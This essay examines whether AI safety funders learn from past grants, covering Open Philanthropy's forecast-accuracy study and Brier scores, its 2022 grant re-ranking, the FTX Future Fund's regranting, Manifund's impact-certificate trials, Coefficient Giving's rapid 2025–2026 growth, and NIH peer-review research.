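Since 2016, Open Philanthropy has encouraged its staff to write down in advance what they expect to happen with grants, as Habryka offered to do for training programs. In 2022 it published a study of how accurate those predictions had been. The predictions cover all the causes it funds, not just AI. No other AI safety funder seems to have published anything comparable.

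### What a written probability protects against

In the study of Nixon's trips, people's memories of their own predictions drifted toward what they thought had happened. Recording forecasts in a database avoids this problem because no one has to rely on memory to score them.

Written probabilities also make it harder to judge a decision by a single result. One success is little evidence of whether a 30% prediction was accurate, so a reviewer has to collect many such predictions and see whether about 30% of them came true. According to *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022), Muehlhauser argued in an internal document that a funder can do this even when it can't measure its impact. The funder may never know whether its grant caused a success, but it can check whether successes happened about as often as it predicted.

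### How the Brier score works

Suppose a grantmaker gives an 80% chance that a group will hire a director this year and a 70% chance that it will publish a report. The group hires the director but doesn't publish the report. To get the Brier score, count an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, square the gap between each forecast and the result, and take the average:

- Director: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
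- Report: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49
- Brier score: (0.04 + 0.49) / 2 = 0.265

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. This grantmaker got one of two predictions right but scored slightly worse than 0.25, because squaring the gap between forecast and outcome penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

The score also rewards honesty. A grantmaker who believes something is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49). Exaggerating to 90% raises the expected score to 0.25, a worse result.

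A good score takes two skills. *Calibration* means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. *Resolution* means giving high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't. Prieto illustrates the difference with a simplified stock market in which half of all stocks rise each month. Someone who gives every stock a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which to buy.

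### Open Philanthropy's record

When Open Philanthropy's grantmakers write up the case for a grant, they can include a table of predictions, each with a probability and a deadline. They later mark each prediction true or false. One grantmaker predicted with 70% confidence that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by January 2018.

By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions and marked 743 of them true or false. About half (382) had come true. The staff's score was 0.217, compared with the 0.250 they would have earned by always saying 50%.

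| Stated probability | Predictions scored | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
| 11–20% | 42 | 24% |
| 21–30% | 73 | 27% |
| 31–40% | 60 | 40% |
| 41–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 51–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 61–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 71–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 81–90% | 41 | 83% |
| 91–100% | 8 | 63% |

The predictions were well calibrated overall, except those above 90%, of which only five of eight came true. With so few predictions, the true rate for that group could be from about 34% to 83% by Prieto's method, but even 83% would mean overconfidence.

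A commenter on Open Philanthropy's forum post about the study noticed a milder version of the same problem at both ends of the table, where unlikely events happened slightly more often than forecast and likely ones slightly less often. Prieto checked this in several ways and found some evidence of slight overconfidence.

The staff do not seem to have been too optimistic in general. Judging by the table, their average probability was about 50%, and 51% of their predictions came true. Only 2% of the predictions were about something bad happening, so general optimism would have pushed the average well above 51%.

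The Brier score can be split into three parts, and Prieto (2022), in *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, gives the figures:

0.004 (miscalibration) − 0.037 (resolution) + 0.250 (uncertainty) = 0.217

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. It is 0.004 here, which is close to perfect. Resolution measures the squared gap between the shares in the right-hand column of the table and the overall average. Uncertainty depends only on how often events happen overall, and is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.250 for events that happen half the time.

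The staff therefore beat the chance score of 0.250 by 0.033, or about 13%. Luck is unlikely to explain a gap that large across 743 predictions, even though predictions about the same grant tend to succeed or fail together. For comparison, Prieto cites scores of 0.21 for untrained participants in the first year of the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, and 0.150 for the forecasting site Metaculus. Those forecasters answered different questions and could update their answers as news came in.

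### What low resolution means for choosing grants

The staff's resolution was about 15% of the highest possible value. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would get the same resolution by sorting events into two equal groups and giving each event in one group a 69% chance and each event in the other a 31% chance. With one event picked from each group, there is a 48% chance that only the 69% event happens and a 10% chance that only the 31% event does. The rest of the time, both happen or neither does, and the forecast doesn't help to choose between them.

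The table shows that the staff had trouble with predictions between 51% and 80%. Those at 51–60%, 61–70% and 71–80% came true 64%, 66% and 69% of the time, respectively. A decision-maker comparing a grant given a 55% chance of reaching its milestone with one given a 75% chance would have been wise to treat them as nearly equal, although some of the similarity in these success rates may be due to chance.

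Even a high resolution wouldn't prove that a funder can pick the better of two applicants. Suppose a grantmaker gives every grantee an 80% chance of hiring someone and a 20% chance of changing a law. If hires are common and new laws are rare, these forecasts will score well without distinguishing one grantee from another. The funder also made most of its predictions about projects it had decided to support, and those predictions can't show whether it was right to reject the others.

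But the score may underestimate what the staff knew. One commenter suggested that they had chosen to predict what they were most unsure about. Even an expert would have low resolution on such questions.

Muehlhauser's explanation is that calibration mostly requires knowing the limits of one's knowledge, while resolution requires gathering information about the subject. Staff made most of their forecasts in seconds or minutes. Calibration is also easy to teach. In 2016 Muehlhauser attended an online class in which two beginners were "grossly overconfident" at first and perfectly calibrated by the last set of questions. Good calibration is useful, but it is therefore only weak evidence that a grantmaker understands AI safety.

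### How far to trust the figures

The same person usually wrote a prediction and later decided whether it had come true. Staff could choose easy questions or give themselves the benefit of the doubt without meaning to. One commenter suspected that some also exaggerated their confidence to sell a grant to their superiors, which might explain the results above 90%.

Many results are also missing. Of the 1,345 predictions that were ready to score, 487 were overdue, mostly because staff wait to score them until a grant comes up for renewal. Staff had looked at another 115 but couldn't or didn't settle them, for example because the wording was too vague. If the overdue predictions did no better than chance, the overall score would rise to about 0.230, and the advantage over chance would fall from 13% to 8%. The overdue predictions would need to average about 0.30, much worse than chance, to eliminate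 the advantage.

Only 13% of the predictions were about outcomes four or more years away. Longer-range predictions were no less accurate, but Prieto thinks staff may have avoided long-range questions that looked too hard. In the Good Judgment Project, where other people chose the questions, forecasts were less accurate when the outcome was further away.

The published examples are mostly about proxy outcomes, such as hires, new offices and the opinion of a trusted expert. One grantmaker gave an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant, which is partly a prediction about the grantmaker's own later advice. None of the examples is about whether a grant reduced the risk from AI.

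Another commenter suggested that a colleague read each write-up and choose the questions. This would make it harder for grantmakers to pick easy ones, and the colleague could ask about what mattered most to the decision. Prieto replied that Open Philanthropy was trying something similar, but that it would be hard to expand because good questions require a lot of background, much of it confidential.

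### Has the forecasting improved?

Prieto wrote in an appendix to slides for a June 2022 workshop, "We don't seem to be getting more accurate over time". This single line, given without yearly figures, is the most direct evidence available on whether the funder's judgment has improved.

It is also weak evidence that there was no improvement. The calibration table implies that individual predictions' scores have a standard deviation of about 0.19. If a funder doubled its advantage over chance, improving its average score from 0.217 to 0.184, it would need about 530 scored predictions in each period to detect the change, by the same formula as for hit rates. Detecting an improvement half as large would take about 2,100 per period, and Open Philanthropy had 743 in total.

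The study's text also doesn't give a separate score for AI grants. Forecasts in three-quarters of the funder's focus areas did better than chance, but Prieto doesn't say whether AI was one of those areas.

The funder later added staff for this work. In *New Grantmaking Program*, Tereick (2024) writes that he joined in August 2023 to lead both its forecasting grants and its internal forecasting. Coefficient Giving closed its separate forecasting fund in March 2026 but says its grantmakers still often make predictions about their grants.

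The funder doesn't appear to have published a new accuracy score since 2022. It should have plenty of data for one, since 1,448 predictions had not yet come due in March 2022 and most of them must have by now. Scoring them by the year they were made, with AI grants listed separately, would be one of the easiest ways to find out whether its forecasts have improved.

Forecasts about global health grants have had similar problems, even though these grants give faster feedback. GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 198 scored forecasts out of 660 made from 2021 to 2023. Staff were again slightly overconfident in both their high and low probabilities, and they tended to expect things to happen sooner than they did.

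### Why old long-range forecasts are hard to score

A longtermist funder would most like to know how accurate its forecasts are over ten years or more. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence from past forecasts but found it difficult to learn much from them.

Many forecasts were too vague to judge. One from 1964 was that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate they had to be to count as reliable. Others were precise, but the statistics needed to check them no longer existed or conflicted. Few included probabilities, which makes calibration hard to judge. A forecaster who is right half the time is very well calibrated if they gave each prediction a 50% chance, but badly overconfident if they gave each one 90%.

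It was also hard to tell which forecasts had been difficult. Someone who correctly predicts that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years has shown no skill. A scorer needs to compare forecasts with a simple method, such as continuing the existing trend, but most old studies didn't include one. Muehlhauser paid researchers to do a new study of long-range forecasts, but its results had some of the same problems.

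The best data came from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had asked experts precise questions about events up to 25 years away. When he published his results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due, so his "long-term" results mostly covered three to five years. Muehlhauser found that accuracy had moved toward chance, but by less than he had assumed, though people often cite these results as showing that expert forecasts are no better than chance after five years.

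Open Philanthropy's 2016 forecast of a 10% chance of a certain kind of advanced AI within 20 years avoids the worst of these problems because it has a number and a date. But even a clear outcome in 2036 would be only weak evidence about the funder's skill. The technology's arrival would favor a 50% forecast over a 10% one by five to one, while its failure to arrive would favor the 10% forecast by less than two to one.

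### How well people have forecast AI

Forecasts over a few years are easier to score. In 2019, Open Philanthropy paid Metaculus for a set of forecasts on AI progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto 2023) compared 69 of them with the results and found that they were only narrowly better than chance. Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks (standard tests) but overestimated growth in computing power and research papers. These errors canceled out, so the forecasts showed no overall bias.

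In 2022, 169 people answered questions about threats to humanity in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in the relevant subject, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. On AI, both groups had given low probabilities to what happened.

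| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

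The same technical advances produced all four results, so the results are closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones. The forecasters overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple methods, predicting no change and extending current trends. The median of many people's forecasts was much more accurate, but still didn't beat extending current trends.

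The correlations between accuracy on these short-term questions and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, so funders can't yet use short-term accuracy to decide whose views on extinction to trust.

People closer to AI safety have sometimes done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. They expected three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion in annualized revenue, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI at Open Philanthropy for years, came third. Her result is impressive, but it is one person's result on about a dozen questions, none of them about grants.

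AI progress since then has surprised even optimists. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a mathematics problem like the Millennium Prize problems around 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He found that the main group who had been too optimistic were leaders of AI companies, and that they were only slightly too optimistic.

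The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a more recent example. In spring 2026, experts predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, a model had reached 3.1 hours.

Early scores can also mislead. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI progress speeding up dramatically as AI took over AI research. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic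 by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. A funder that concluded in February that such forecasts were too aggressive might have had to reverse that conclusion within the year.

People who forecast technology well may not be as good at forecasting the other things that determine whether grants work. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the best-known AI forecasters did well on technical progress but poorly on politics and culture. For example, *AI 2027* predicted that China would bring its AI laboratories together by mid-2026, but companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot still compete. This matters to funders because many of their grants now aim to influence policy.

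### From better forecasts to better grants

Prieto wasn't sure how predictions affected Open Philanthropy's grant decisions, but guessed that decision-makers treated them as one piece of evidence among others. Some staff didn't find writing predictions valuable, partly because the predictions seemed disconnected from decisions. Prieto also pointed out that accurate forecasts don't guarantee good decisions, because an event's likelihood has nothing to do with its importance.

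This is a particular problem for hits-based giving. Suppose a project has a 5% chance of an enormous success, and a grantmaker puts it at 1%. That fivefold error could easily lead the funder to reject the project, but it worsens the grantmaker's expected Brier score by only (0.05 − 0.01)², or 0.0016. A funder could therefore have an excellent score and still be bad at estimating the probabilities it cares about most.

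In *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* (2026), a forecaster who once ranked first on the prediction site Manifold estimates that effective altruists have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting and sees no proof that the spending led to better decisions. The head of the Forecasting Research Institute, which received some of that money, replied that most of the evidence is confidential.

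In one public example, forecasts influenced Coefficient Giving's grants. Participants in the 2022 tournament expected AI to master most existing benchmarks within a few years, which helped persuade the funder to invite proposals for better benchmarks. The participants were right, though it happened faster than they expected. Nobody has shown that the resulting grants were better than the ones the funder would have made otherwise.

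AI may soon remove one obstacle, the shortage of staff time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that the best AI systems now roughly match superforecasters on a test that includes questions from prediction markets. A funder could give such a system full applications and have it produce hundreds of careful forecasts, including some for rejected applicants. The funder would have to start with new grants, because a recent model's training data may include the outcomes of old ones.

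## What funders changed after looking back

Funders may make different grants because they learned from old ones, but they also change course when they gain or lose money or change their minds about AI, which doesn't show that they have become better at choosing grants. Since 2022, the biggest changes at Coefficient Giving have mostly followed changes in its budget and in its view of how soon powerful AI will arrive. The clearest change in response to results was at Manifund, a much smaller funder, after it tested a new way of paying for projects.

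### Open Philanthropy's pause and re-ranking

As FTX collapsed in November 2022, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments on AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism. It honored existing commitments and still made some urgent grants that looked very likely to clear a higher funding bar. Karnofsky said he was raising the bar because groups that had counted on FTX would now turn to Open Philanthropy, whose capital had shrunk with a fall in the shares of Meta (Facebook's parent company) and whose spending was already rising. None of these reasons concerned how earlier grants had turned out.

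The pause ended around the turn of the year. In Open Philanthropy's *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, Karnofsky explained how the staff set the new bar. They ranked nearly all the longtermist grants Open Philanthropy had made in the previous 18 months, along with a number of FTX's. They ranked one grant above another if they would choose it when they could make only one of the two. Each team lead ranked their own team's grants, using rough estimates and intuition, and Karnofsky merged the lists. Sometimes they ranked the first $1 million of a grant well above the next $1 million, because extra money for the same project usually achieves less.

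The staff then worked out how much they could spend each year. If investments return 5% a year after inflation, a funder that spends 8% of its starting capital each year will run out in about 20 years, and one that spends 5.5% will run out in about 50. They divided the ranking into tiers and chose a cutoff that gave a sustainable budget. Open Philanthropy would fund anything as good as a tier 4 grant, and would fund tier 5 grants under certain conditions, such as when the investigation was quick.

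About 40% of the money from those 18 months had gone to grants in tier 4 or better, and about 70% to grants in tier 5 or better. Karnofsky thought 55% was a reasonable estimate of the share that would have passed. He stressed that this didn't make the other 45% bad grants, and he was right, because more of them would have passed with a larger budget.

The 55% also depends heavily on a few large grants. One commenter counted 142 longtermist grants since July 2021, worth about $235 million. The ten largest made up $129 million of that. Moving one of those ten across the cutoff would change the figure by about five percentage points on average.

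The exercise was a weak judgment of past grants. Even the oldest grants were only 18 months old, so few had produced results, and the people ranking them had usually made them. When a commenter asked how much better a grant now had to be, Karnofsky had no good answer. He said the staff had ranked the grants largely because longtermist grants are hard to put numbers on.

But the ranking could be very useful now. If Coefficient Giving still has it, it is a dated record of which grants staff thought were best, and most of the results should be in. Reviewers who hadn't seen the tiers could check whether the top half did better than the bottom half. With 71 grants in each half, they would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 63% of the top half and 40% of the bottom half had succeeded. They would also have to allow for the possibility that groups near the bottom did worse because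 the ranking led the funder to give them less afterwards.

Several commenters wanted Open Philanthropy to publish the tiers. People from Rethink Priorities and Lightcone volunteered to have theirs published, and another commenter volunteered any future organization, "but only if the tier is pretty good". A voluntary list would have been skewed toward good tiers for that reason. Others worried that readers would treat a tier as a verdict on an organization when it applied only to one grant. One commenter understood that even the grantees hadn't learned their own tiers.

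### What people learned from FTX's regranting

The FTX Future Fund's main experiment was *regranting*, giving individuals budgets to make grants on its behalf. It hoped they would find projects it would have missed and help new people get started. The fund began with 21 regrantors, soon had more than 100, and set aside over $100 million for six months of regranting. Budgets ranged from $100,000 to a few million dollars. Staff screened each recommendation, mainly for possible harms and conflicts of interest, and usually decided within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors partly according to whether it later chose to support the projects they had started.

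Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022), in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, compared this with the fund's other ways of giving.

| Method | Grants and investments | Money | The fund's own assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | The method it was most excited about |
| Open call for applications | 69, from over 1,700 applications | $26 million | Somewhat worse than expected |
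| Grants found by staff | 25 | $73 million | About as expected |

The fund had opened only four months earlier, so it was mostly judging how well the process worked. It thought regranting had done better than expected at finding unfamiliar projects and avoiding waste, but that it was too early to say whether the new projects would succeed. To support the claim about waste, the fund estimated that about 80% of the money had gone to grants it would probably have been happy to make anyway. This shows that the regrantors had similar taste to the staff, but not whether that taste was good. The fund hadn't published any numerical expectations, so nobody can check what "better than expected" meant.

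At least one of the fund's lessons may have been wrong. The fund was disappointed that its open call attracted few founders from outside effective altruism, but a longer, better-advertised call might have attracted more. A commenter pointed out that the call was open for only three weeks, which is not long for someone with a full-time job to come up with a fundable project. Another person didn't hear about the fund until weeks after the deadline, despite following FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, on Twitter.

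The fund was unusually well placed to test regranting because it had partly randomized who received a budget and who could only recommend grants. One commenter suggested using differences like this to study what makes a good grantmaker, and following up a few years later with applicants just above and below the cutoff. The fund planned a systematic review of regranting for October 2022, but FTX collapsed the next month and the review doesn't appear to have been published.

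Manifund adopted the model in 2023 but made its regrantors' names public. In its review of that year, Manifund reported that the program's anonymous donor, who had provided about $1.5 million, thought the grants were somewhat better than expected. The donor formed this view only a few months after the program began, so it can't have depended much on results. Manifund also found that the five experts with budgets of about $400,000 were mostly too busy to look for grants. Several rushed to use up their budgets at the end of the year, and Manifund thought it unlikely that the best opportunities had all appeared in December. More than half of FTX's regrantors had made no grants by mid-2022, so giving someone a budget often isn't enough to get them to use it.

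In November 2026, people were still arguing about the lessons of FTX's regranting program. In the discussion of Young (2026), *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Austin Chen of Manifund thought the major errors were "of omission not commission". Chen gave no examples, and errors of omission are hard to check because nobody records the grants they never considered. Chen has a stake in the question because Manifold, which he co-founded, received $1 million through the program.

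Chen also questioned keeping the regrantors' names private. He respected the reason, which was to avoid distorting relationships in the community, but thought the secrecy "maybe didn't really work". In 2022 one commenter had defended it, arguing that people would flatter known regrantors, but admitted that it increased the risk of favoritism. Young has since heard that groups of friends performed for regrantors anyway, and that at least one regrantor funded people they found attractive. If these secondhand stories are true, secrecy didn't prevent the flattery and probably made the favoritism harder to see.

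Young's main criticism was that nobody had investigated the donors. He thought it was "obvious in hindsight" that Coefficient Giving should have paid for investigations of both Bankman-Fried and its own donors, Moskovitz and Tuna. Because this judgment was made in hindsight, it calls for caution. Young didn't cite anyone who had proposed such investigations before the collapse, and FTX's professional investors missed the fraud too. Still, checking major donors would have been a sensible policy whatever happened later. If an investigation cost $1 million and a donor's collapse would do $100 million of damage, the investigation would be worth it if it had at least a 1% chance of preventing that damage. Reviewing every grant the Future Fund made wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the problem was the source of the money.

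### Paying for projects after they succeed

With *retroactive funding*, a funder pays for what a project achieved after it is finished. People need money to do the work before then, so some versions use *impact certificates*, which are like shares in a charitable project. Suppose a founder sells half the shares to an investor for $1,000. If judges later decide the project did $5,000 worth of good and the funder buys all the shares at that price, the investor gets $2,500. Investors make money by predicting which projects the judges will value, so the funder doesn't have to make that prediction.

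In March 2023, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten and the prediction site Manifold promised to spend at least $20,000 on impact certificates for forecasting projects. Investors funded 18 projects, and five judges valued them about six months later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results*, only one of the 18 made its investors a profit at the judges' median valuations. Alexander and Manifold's Austin Chen then raised their offers for two projects they particularly liked, which brought the number of profitable projects to three. Investors had spent $33,220 on work that the judges valued at $21,125, and the higher offers raised that total to $31,125.

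The investors missed most of the best opportunities. They put $8,000 into prediction market subsidies that the judges struggled to see the point of. The most successful project, a series of classes on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland, cost its only investor $300, and the judges valued it at $7,500. It produced 36% of the original total value with less than 1% of the money, although this was partly because the teacher had asked for so little. No one invested in the Base Rate Times, a news-style website for forecasts, because its creator valued it at $20,000, whereas an ordinary grant could have just covered his costs. He built it anyway, and the judges valued it at $6,000, more than all but one of the funded projects.

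The judges also had trouble valuing the projects, even though they could see what the projects had done. One judge valued a scheme to pay for investigative journalism in India at $50,000, more than twice what any other judge gave all 18 projects combined. The median value for the scheme was $1,000. Alexander valued the Maryland classes at $100,000, based on a rough calculation of how many donors and workers they might produce, while most of the judges gave between $5,000 and $10,000. So the investors were predicting the judges' opinions, which may not be close to how much good the projects did.

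Alexander gave the trial 4 out of 10, while Manifund, which ran it, gave it 7. Manifund then tried certificates in several other settings.

- Open Philanthropy held an essay contest with $225,000 in prizes. Five essayists agreed to issue certificates, and none of them won.
- In Alexander's 2024 grant round, 33 projects received $1.35 million directly. Twelve others that he had turned down raised about $50,000 from investors.
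- A fund for projects related to Manifold paid out $16,000 to 12 of them. The best had received no money in advance, so a simple prize would probably have worked just as well. Manifold's staff also grew tired of evaluating the projects, and the last evaluations were a month late.

At the end of 2023, Manifund had called certificates its most exciting project. After these trials, it was less excited and reported that it still hadn't found a case where certificates "led to better funding decisions". It turned to regranting, prizes and events. This is a good example of a funder changing its plans because of results, but the results arrived within months and the sums were small, so the mistake was easy to see and admit. The trials had too few investors to show whether a large market would work.

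Waiting longer doesn't always make results easier to judge. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* follows up on Alexander's ordinary grants, few of which concern AI. One paid for a campaign to change Seattle's voting system. The proposal failed, but a reform the city council had put forward to compete with it unexpectedly passed. Alexander couldn't say whether this counted as a success. Another grant led to a published survey on whether people accept medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Alexander liked the paper but found its effects hard to measure "even now when we know exactly what the end product was". Six of the first 24 grantees listed sent no update.

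Alexander also used the results to reconsider his rules. In *Open Questions For Future ACX Grants Rounds*, he asked whether to fund for-profit companies, since some of his best past grants had gone to them. He also gave an argument against it: venture capitalists already look for good companies, so the ones they reject may not be worth funding. The best way to settle this would be to compare all the companies he has funded with all the nonprofits.

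### Bigger and faster grants in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, as much as in all of 2025. It has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. It approved one grant, $10 million for a new institute to bring top mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation.

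The funder sees the need as urgent mainly because it thinks AI that transforms society may arrive within a few years, and because it wants groups to grow now so they can use new donors' money well later. It also says it is finding many exciting opportunities, but it doesn't claim that a review of old grants led it to spend more.

Coefficient Giving also raised its 2026 global health budget for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, mainly, it said, because it expected more future giving from Good Ventures and others. This suggests that much of the growth in its AI safety grants that year came from having more money to give, and not only from faster AI progress.

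Open Philanthropy's view about AI has also changed. In the discussion of the 2023 re-ranking, a commenter asked why it planned to spread its money over 20 to 50 years when powerful AI might arrive much sooner. The funder replied that it might want extra money for a "crunch time" closer to the arrival of such AI. After looking over its ranking, it also didn't think the grants just below the bar were good enough to justify spending faster. It now says that people who expected powerful AI soon "are looking increasingly correct". The 2026 surge could mean that the funder was too slow before, or that it waited for the right moment as planned. To tell which, outsiders would need to know what conditions for speeding up it set out in 2023.

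The strongest sign of learning from experience is in technical AI safety. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, agreed with a critic that a staff shortage had limited its grants in this area too much, but added that a search for missed opportunities had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. Alexander Berger later acknowledged a slow start. The team then published a detailed call for proposals and simplified its approvals, and its giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The funder noticed a problem and increased its giving, but nobody has shown that the new grants are better than the old ones.

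Coefficient Giving also draws a lesson from its successes. Berger writes that "early bets compound" and that many of its most important grantees didn't look important at first. He gives MATS and the movement to build more housing as examples. He adds that many of its best grants went to organizations it had to help create. This fits with *Project Tailwind*, its 2026 call for founders to start ambitious AI safety initiatives, and with Zabel's earlier shift from evaluating opportunities to creating them. But Berger chose these cases because they worked, and he doesn't say how many similar bets failed.

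The lesson less clearly supports Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for Resolution, a new research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. MATS began with $250,000, and the funder could see how it was doing before giving it more. The $160 million could instead fund 640 grants the size of MATS's first, enough to learn a lot about which kinds of project succeed. But if powerful AI is only a few years away, there may be no time to start small and wait for results.

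The funder did hold back some of the money. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the group needs. These conditions limit the waste if Resolution can't grow, but they don't test whether its research is any good. Resolution's stated aim is to make progress toward alignment that people can be more confident in, or to find evidence of why alignment is hard. Both would be valuable, but researchers in almost any honest program could claim to have done one or the other. Without a more specific standard, a later review could be as uninformative as the one Open Philanthropy promised for its OpenAI grant but never published.

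Funders may soon have far more to spend. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports Berger's projection that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. Anthropic did so in November. Only part of this money would go to AI safety, and the field's budget would then depend on the value of the companies it is supposed to scrutinize. A fall in AI shares could force funders to raise their bar quickly, as the fall in Meta's shares helped to do in 2022. They would again have to rank their recent grants before most of the results were in.

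### Safeguards against hindsight

Outsiders can now start an audit from Manifund's *Trace*, a public database that collects AI safety grants from many funders' published records. They could use it to draw a random sample of grants instead of picking famous ones. But it can only include what funders make public, so it leaves out private grants and rejected applicants.

| Safeguard | Use in 2025 and 2026 |
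|---|---|
| Written predictions | In use at Coefficient Giving, but with no published accuracy score since 2022 |
| Payment in stages | In use for Resolution, with conditions on growth but not on research results |
| Outside evaluation | Planned for 2027 at the Transformative AI Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund's successor |
| Published record of dissent | No current example found |
| Re-scoring of old applications with results hidden | No public example found |
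| Follow-up of rejected applicants | No systematic public example found |

The missing safeguards all take staff time, which is scarce. Hazell estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this work (*What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, 2026). If they give away $1 billion a year, each is responsible for $17 million to $33 million. Hazell, who is one of them, says organizations such as Coefficient Giving have a strong record of starting groups and careers that wouldn't otherwise have existed. Because each grantmaker handles so much money, stopping to check this claim means delaying a lot of new grants.

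Faster approvals also leave fewer opinions to record. Six Long-Term Future Fund managers scored John Wentworth's grant in 2021, whereas two people can now approve a typical grant at Coefficient Giving. Before discussing a grant, those two could each take a few minutes to write down how likely they think it is to succeed and what would change their minds.

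## What science funding and venture capital show about learning

Even a grantmaker who writes down every prediction will wait years for results and have only a few to compare. Science funders and venture capitalists wait about as long, but researchers can match tens of thousands of their choices with what happened later. If people in those fields choose successful projects only slightly better than chance, AI safety funders have little reason to expect to do much better.

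### What review scores predict

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Panels of scientists score its applications, and it mostly funds them in order of score. In a 2015 paper, the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha followed 137,215 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They compared each grant's percentile score, where 0 is best and 100 is worst, with the papers, citations and patents that the grant produced.

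When a grant's score was one standard deviation (about 10 points) worse, its papers had 18.6% fewer citations. Part of that gap may exist because panels favor well-known scientists, whose papers attract citations anyway. But the gap was still 14.8% when Li and Agha compared applicants with similar publication records, past grants and institutions, so the panels seem to have noticed something in the proposals that wasn't in the applicants' résumés.

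Li and Agha found that the review panels were best at predicting the biggest successes, which is encouraging for hits-based giving. Projects scored 10 points worse produced 22.1% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1%, compared with 16.0% fewer in the most-cited 5%. Li and Agha found no sign that the panels could screen out projects that led to little-cited papers.

*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) drew a much gloomier conclusion from the same data. It covered only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Among these grants, scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. When a grant with above-average citations was compared with one with below-average citations, the more cited grant had the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50%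 by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

Part of the disagreement comes from *range restriction*. A score that separates strong proposals from weak ones looks less useful when only strong ones are left. Dropping the scores worse than 20 reduced their standard deviation from 10.2 points to about 5.6. If each point still mattered as much, this alone would cut the share of variation that scores explain by 70%.

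But the two papers also describe a similar relationship in different ways. The average grant in Li and Agha's sample had 291 citations, so 18.6% is about 54 citations. The standard deviation between grants was 574. Squaring 54/574 gives about 0.009, so by this rough calculation, scores explained only about 1% of the variation in the full sample too. Li and Agha found that scores matter most among the best-rated grants, so narrowing the range probably didn't lower this figure much.

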